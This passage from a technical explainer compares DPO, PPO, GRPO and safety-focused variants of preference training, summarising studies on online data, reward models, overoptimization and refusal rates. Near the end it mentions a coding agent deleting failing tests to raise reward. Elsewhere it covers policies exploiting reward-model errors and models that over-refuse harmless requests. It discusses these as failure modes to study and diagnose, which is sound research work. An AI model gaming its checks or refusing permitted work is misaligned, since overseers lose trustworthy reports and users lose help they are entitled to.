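DPO depended just as heavily on its data. When Xu and colleagues applied it to a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of the answers were safe. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of +2.46, which is above PPO's score in the table. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe produced the 95.8% in the table but eliminated DPO's gain in helpfulness.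 PPO avoided this trade-off, reaching 99.6% safe answers and a helpfulness score of +4.47 after the same preliminary fine-tuning.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller gap. The study trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method, using the same labeled data from five datasets in turn. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was higher with every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant.

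| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety lead comes entirely from one dataset, conversations from the public website Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of PPO's lead in reasoning.

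The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the same five datasets. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters greatly improved its ability to pick the best of 16 answers, but raised the PPO-trained policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain was in grade-school mathematics.

Both papers predate the fixes to value network training from 2025 and 2026, so PPO might do better now.

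### Does DPO need new answers?

Xu and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong with fixed data. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only labeled pair prefers A to B. If the policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+(b/a)^\beta\right)$$

The loss is lowest whenever $b=0$, including when the policy writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. The KL penalty in PPO would rule this policy out because the reference model never writes C. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty would discourage a shift toward answers like C but not forbid it. If training used new answers, the reward model could also score C once the policy began to write it.

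In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on newly generated answers with training on a fixed set, without a value network in either case. Both versions used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between two answers' log-ratios toward a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled the data in place of human judges. The offline version trained the policy directly on those labels. The online version used them to train a smaller preference model, which labeled pairs of answers the policy had just generated.

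The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its lead was large on summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller on the other two datasets. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

The online version had two advantages, new answers and a separate preference model. To separate their effects, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run along with its label, shuffled the pairs, and trained the starting model on them. The offline version then had the same answers, labelled by the same preference model, but this helped very little on three of the four datasets. The online version's gains seem to depend on training on answers while the policy is still likely to write them. A little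 shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

Offline training on high-quality answers did not match online training. When both answers in each pair came from the end of the online run, offline training only slightly improved the starting model, even though the policy that generated those answers had a high win rate. Pairs that included an answer from the starting model worked better. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly.

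Training on a model's new answers can also give worse results than training on existing ones. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on either a public dataset's answers or the model's own, using the same preference model to label both. The table shows win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

| Model | Before | After DPO on the dataset's answers | After DPO on its own answers |
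|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr at first gained more from the dataset's answers, but after a round of training on them, it gained more from its own. In the next round, its own answers raised the win rate to 33.3%, while more of the dataset's answers raised it to only 23.8%. Sun and colleagues propose that a model benefits first from diverse answers and later from high-quality ones. In other words, a weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little from choosing between two of its own. The main test covered only three models, so the boundary between the stages is still rough, but the result is a good reason to start with existing data when the model is weak.

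*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and that both did much better than offline DPO. This held whether or not a program could mark the answers. A semi-online version of DPO, which updated the answer-writing model less often, performed nearly as well as the fully online one. Pairwise comparison and group baselines therefore seem about equally good ways to use new answers.

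### Why would a separate reward model help?

The reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point by proving that two-stage RLHF and direct training produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the best solution each time. The version of the theorem with a reference model also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy.

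In practice, the two-stage method still performed better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimizer and no value network in both arms. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model of the same size as the policy picked the best and worst as a new preference pair. Both arms took the same number of training steps with the same settings. The online arm's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of preference data.

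They argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that don't correspond to any simple rule. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries. A separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, even though both started from the same network and used the same data.

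The explanation predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much easier. Online training then improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To judge a summary by this measure, a model has to know what the reference says. Online training brought no improvement, although a further pass of offline DPO brought a slight one.

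Both predictions held, but other explanations also fit the results. A fixed dataset covers a much larger share of the possible two-word summaries than of the possible full-length ones, so new answers add less when summaries are two words long. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts and may have been inaccurate.

Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the answers also matters. They built a dataset in which the starting policy wrote both answers and GPT-4o chose the better one. The first round of online training then did no better than offline DPO, though another round starting from the DPO-trained model still helped. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the change of labeler may have contributed. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs are also hard to explain by simple rules alone, because they already carried the preference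 model's labels. Most plausibly, the reward model and the new answers both help.

### When should each method win?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the networks can't represent everything they need to. They assumed unlimited preference data, perfect optimization and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and scored each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

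| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy network can't represent the optimal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF still learns that reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO picks the policy that best fits the preference labels, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Online DPO, which trains on newly generated answers, can end up with the same inferior policy. If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the optimal policy.

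No real network meets these conditions exactly, and a developer can't observe which cell of the table applies. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score finished answers. DPO uses no separate value network, but its policy has to get the probability of every token right, which means also learning the implicit value function $V^*$ for every partial answer.

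Limited data creates a similar difference. Suppose an answer has $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward, and there are $n$ labeled pairs. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward model's error shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 that affect the reward, and a million pairs, these expressions are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because a reward that depends on a few features can produce a value function that depends on nearly all of them.

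The proof is less relevant to practice than these figures suggest, because achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally too slow. For a practical alternative, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is about 0.008 in the example. This is larger than DPO's minimum error of 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical method is better here.

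Their experiments offer some practical support. The researchers trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies from GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward models recovered preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce. In other tests, RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and did worse when they trained only a small part of the reward model. All the tests used three seeds, but GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

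The theory also helps explain why studies disagree about whether DPO or PPO works better. Shi and colleagues point out that the original DPO paper, in which DPO beat PPO, used a fairly weak reward model. PPO did best in Xu and colleagues' programming tests, where the reward was nearly perfect.

### Comparisons from 2026 and current practice

Recent controlled comparisons show no fixed ranking of the methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, and none outperformed the original. One form of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the order of the methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons above used a single model size, so their results might not hold for larger models.

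DPO, GRPO and PPO had almost the same average score across eight kinds of task in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Before | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 3 billion | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.23 |

These ties are weak evidence about how the algorithms compare, because training barely changed the scores. On SmolLM, two of the three methods made the model slightly worse.

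Changing the DPO loss usually brings modest gains. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a variant called CPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with CPO had a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.6% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, CPO led DPO by 3.7 points.

Testing a reward model without generating new answers would also help. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes one such method, d-DPO, in its comparisons. d-DPO trains a preference model on the labeled pairs, then trains the policy's implicit rewards to match that model's scores. Comparing d-DPO with ordinary DPO tests the preference model's contribution, and comparing it with iterative DPO comes closer to testing the effect of new answers.

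Public information about which methods developers use for preference training is incomplete. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues listed Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as open models trained with DPO, while Xu and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO. These examples are weak evidence about current models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full training recipes for their latest ones. Open developers now mostly use GRPO and related methods for reinforcement learning, but a model trained with GRPO on mathematics may have learned from preferences in some other way. Even when a developer reports using DPO, readers also need to know who wrote the answers and how recently, because collecting new pairs after every round makes the process close to online training.

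## What does the choice change for safety training?

Most of the comparisons so far measured average performance, but safety training often targets failures that are already rare. An error in the training signal can also make a model more harmful instead of just slowing its learning. Whether training uses a value network seems to matter less for safety than the reward, the preference pairs, and how training weighs harm against helpfulness. Direct preference training carries the extra risk of making a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when no pair in the data prefers a harmful answer to a refusal.

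### Rare failures

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. About 92% of groups of eight answers then consist entirely of refusals, since $0.99^8$ is about 0.923. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one failure, with these advantages:

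| Baseline | The failure | Refusals in the same group | Refusals in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate value network | −0.99 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| RLOO, 8 answers | −1.00 | +0.14 | 0 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0 |

Group baselines still penalize failures. A failure almost always shares its group with refusals, so in 10,000 answers, about 100 failures get a strong negative advantage with any of the three baselines. Groups containing only refusals lose just the +0.01 advantage that each refusal would otherwise get, and RLOO compensates with larger positive advantages in mixed groups. RLOO's updates are the same on average as those with a value network, and only slightly noisier. A value network would need a typical error below about 0.04 to be less noisy than RLOO here.

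GRPO's correction is larger because it divides by the standard deviation. A single failure among $K$ answers gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{K-1}$, which is −2.6 for eight answers and −7.9 for 64. PPO can have the same effect if it normalizes advantages over a batch of such prompts, in which case each failure gets about −10. Larger corrections can do harm when the judge marks answers incorrectly. If it wrongly marks 1% of refusals as failures, about half of the apparent failures are good refusals, and normalization enlarges their penalties too.

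Replacing the all-refusal groups, as DAPO does, takes a lot of computation at this failure rate, because the policy would have to write about 13 groups, or 104 answers, for each mixed one. S3AC's prompt selection would be counterproductive, because it would treat these prompts as nearly mastered and accept only about a third of them. It would be better to look for prompts on which the model fails more often. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this over three rounds of training. As the model learned to handle most of the existing safety prompts, researchers attacked it themselves and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

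If the model never refuses a request, all its answers again get the same reward of 0, and a value network that correctly predicts this also gives them an advantage of 0. Reinforcement learning can help only once the model has some chance of refusing, which fine-tuning on written refusals could provide.

A value network could still help by locating where an answer becomes harmful, such as when a refusal continues with "but in general it works like this". The PPO and GRPO comparisons described earlier used mathematics, games and agent tasks, so they don't show how much this would help with rare harmful answers.

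### Which errors does training exploit?

Training a policy to maximize the reward model's score also trains it to exploit the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives extra reward to any answer that ends with a safety warning, the policy will learn to add warnings, even to harmful instructions.

A value network's errors only add noise when λ = 1, but they can bias the policy's updates when λ is lower. Even then, if the network trains on observed rewards, the answers that exploit an error also provide the data to correct it, whereas a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

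Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits a reward model. They let one fixed reward model stand in for human judgment and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. They then optimized answers against the imperfect model and tracked the score from the fixed one. For reinforcement learning, the fixed model's score follows the curve

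$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. True quality improves as the policy moves away from the reference model, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and then falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset.

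Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, and the same curve fitted them well. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it declined little or not at all.

A developer could easily miss the decline. Among models of the same size, win rate had no clear relationship with the training loss or with how accurately the implicit rewards ranked answers. The developer therefore has to evaluate newly written answers to know when to stop training. The models exploited length, but controlling for it did not solve the problem.

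The cause in direct training is that the loss does little to stop probability from moving to unseen answers, whereas in RLHF the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this shift in probability by training a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices. All three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

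Overfitting remains a problem in safety training. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to the model understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. Their method, B-DPO, uses a measure of mutual information to adjust how strongly each answer affects the update. They report that it improves safety while keeping general abilities competitive.

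### How DPO can weaken refusals

Rare failures affect DPO differently from reinforcement learning. If a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, two answers to that prompt are both refusals 98% of the time. In reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, a group baseline gives both refusals in such a pair zero advantage. But if a DPO dataset includes the pair, a labeler has to choose the better refusal, and training then makes the other one less likely relative to it.

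Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that using DPO to train a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two answers to each prompt, and labeled the refusal as preferred. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training did not aim to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

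As explained earlier, DPO can lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin and colleagues studied where the lost probability goes. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its current features by a vector for that token. If the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens with vectors $w_+$ and $w_-$, a DPO update to the features changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

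$$w_z\cdot(w_+-w_-)$$

For example, let each vector be one number for how strongly the word expresses disagreement: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is labelled as preferable to "Never", the difference is 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying each word's number by this difference gives score changes proportional to −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, but real models behaved similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

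For longer answers, they measure how similar the model's features are for the two answers, using what they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big)-\Big\lVert\sum_k h^+_k\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the features from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score means more similar answers. On general preference data, training on groups of pairs with higher scores made the preferred answers' probability fall further, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made it rise. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the effect.

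The researchers tested three remedies, and all of them prevented the drop in refusals:

- Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, clearly raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back.
- Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers helped less than filtering did.
- Using answers from a varied set of other models, labeled by people, avoided the fall in the preferred answers' probability.

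The low-scoring pairs usually contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. This fits the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that removing pairs of safe answers made the model safer. But at a refusal rate of 99%, only one pair in 50 contains both a refusal and a harmful answer, so a developer who needs such pairs would have to sample many answers or find harder prompts.

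Online training should limit the damage, because the judge would give low scores to any harmful answers the policy began to write. Razin and colleagues collected all their answers before training, so they did not test this. Their two models are also small by current standards.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) changed the loss instead of the data, arguing that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. One part of their new loss trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, and the other reduces its knowledge of harmful material. They report that this made models much more resistant to attacks, including those that supply the opening words of a harmful answer.

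### Setting a limit on harm

A single preference label mixes helpfulness with safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so labelers have to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues had labelers rank answers separately for helpfulness and safety, and also mark whether each answer was safe in all 14 categories of harm. Agreement between labelers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

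Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels, with a cost of zero marking the boundary between safe and harmful. The policy then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. The method computes separate advantages for reward and cost, $\hat A^R$ and $\hat A^C$. Leaving aside PPO's clip, the policy in effect trains on

$$\hat A=\frac{\hat A^R-\mu\,\hat A^C}{1+\mu}$$

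The multiplier $\mu$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose an answer has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +0.5. With $\mu=1$, the combined advantage is +0.25, so training reinforces the answer. With $\mu=4$, the combined advantage is −0.2, so training discourages the answer.

Separate value predictions for reward and cost are useful here because they can be recombined each time $\mu$ changes, whereas a prediction of only the combined score would be out of date. A group baseline can do the same without a value network by averaging rewards and costs separately. By the earlier count for 8-billion-parameter models, adding a cost model and a second full value network to PPO would raise the memory requirement from 288 GB to 432 GB.

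Over three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model, Safe RLHF reduced the share of answers that people marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also judged the final model more helpful. Each round added new labels and the later ones added new attacks, so the multiplier was not the only cause. In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should give a similar policy, so the multiplier's main benefit may be that it finds a good weight without many separate runs.

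A limit on average cost is a weak safeguard against rare failures. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −0.79, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

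**Direct methods.** Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, built a safety limit into DPO and reported higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same limit. SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, aims for a stricter rule, under which no unsafe answer has any probability. It needs only preference pairs and a label for whether each answer is safe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. The loss is then

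$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\Delta\,(u_l-u_w)\big)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are DPO's implicit rewards, and $u$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The margin $\Delta$ applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. With $\Delta=2$, such a pair has about 1.8 times as much influence at the start of training as a pair of safe answers.

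Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the best policy. Under the strict rule, the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite, so subtracting a finite number makes no difference. Real training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so the margin does affect the result. *BSO* (2026) therefore describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. SafeDPO also keeps pairs in which both answers are safe, and Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs could reduce refusals.

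In their own tests, Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO makes nearly 100% of answers safe, at the cost of more cautious behavior. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, set out to reduce that caution. Their loss has one term for preferences and one that keeps both answers close to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

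The number $\tau$ has the opposite effect to SafeDPO's margin, because it reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The second term is zero when an answer's probability matches the reference model's and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. The loss can therefore distinguish cases that DPO cannot, such as the earlier example, where log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −2 and −7. Before multiplying by β, Suan's second term is 1.29 in the first case and 3.24 in the second. In a training run with a Gemma 2 model, the preferred answers' probability fell markedly with DPO and SafeDPO but not with Suan.

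Cherednichenko and Klypa tested eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on general instructions, then trained it on a public safety dataset. The table shows averages across the models for the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, the share of harmless requests the models refused on OR-Bench, and helpfulness from 1 to 5 on AlpacaEval, as scored by a language model.

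| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan does better than IPO overall. Compared with DPO, it refuses far fewer harmless requests but lets through more than twice as many harmful ones, so a developer worried about rare but serious harm might prefer DPO.

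The loss may explain part of this trade-off. As written, its first term uses an answer's total log-probability, which falls with length. Suppose the safe answer is a short refusal with a log-probability of −10, and the harmful answer is long and has a log-probability of −150. The policy already ranks the pair correctly by a huge margin, so the first term has almost no effect, even if the policy often produces other harmful answers. Training on pairs whose two answers are similar in length would show whether this matters.

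The comparison also favored Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings partly on the benchmarks they report but used published defaults for the other methods. Some models trained with SafeDPO became less helpful than they had been before any fine-tuning, so those runs may have had unsuitable settings.

Suan's tests did not include PPO, GRPO or Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues did compare SafeDPO with Safe RLHF, and they describe SafeDPO's balance of safety and helpfulness as competitive. But the two methods differ in their data, loss, networks and source of answers, so the result cannot show what the value predictions contributed.

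### Can a value network be useful after training?

Developers usually discard the value network after training, but it might still help guide generation. At each step, the policy could write several continuations, and the system could keep the one with the highest predicted reward. With a network trained to predict harm, the system could also stop an answer partway through if it is likely to become harmful.

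The closest evidence comes from mathematics and is not encouraging for ordinary value networks. In the GenAC experiments described earlier, a one-pass network picked the best of eight continuations only somewhat more often than guessing would. A network that reasoned first did better, but it had to write out an analysis for each judgment. In the TPPO experiments, a value network trained with ordinary PPO could not predict whether an answer's chance of success would rise or fall. Some of the most accurate value networks also need information unavailable in normal use, such as the correct answer or hidden tests.

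Choosing answers by predicted reward also makes the system vulnerable to the value network's errors, which don't bias policy training when λ = 1. Suppose eight continuations are equally good and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The continuation with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 0.14 on average. Selection therefore favors continuations that the network overrates, just as a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. Choosing better continuations also changes how answers develop, so the network's predictions, which are about the original policy, become less accurate.

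*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that a developer can trade off reward against cost at generation time. Its method, LARA, keeps the language model frozen and adjusts how the system chooses its output. LARA doesn't reuse a value network from earlier training, so the paper doesn't show whether such a network would be accurate enough for this use.

A value network could also help developers check which behaviors the reward favors. If its prediction rises whenever a coding agent deletes a failing test, the reward probably favors deleting tests, and developers could look for the fault before releasing the model. The prediction would be evidence about the reward and the policy's usual results, but not about the policy's reasons for acting, especially if the two networks share no weights. No published experiment seems to have tested whether auditors find more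 reward errors by using a value network than by reading high-scoring answers.

Critic-free and direct training leave no value network to inspect. With DPO, a developer can instead examine the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, as in the earlier example of a summary with a false salary. This requires no extra training, but comparing whole answers is a poor way to train log-ratios to identify mistaken steps.
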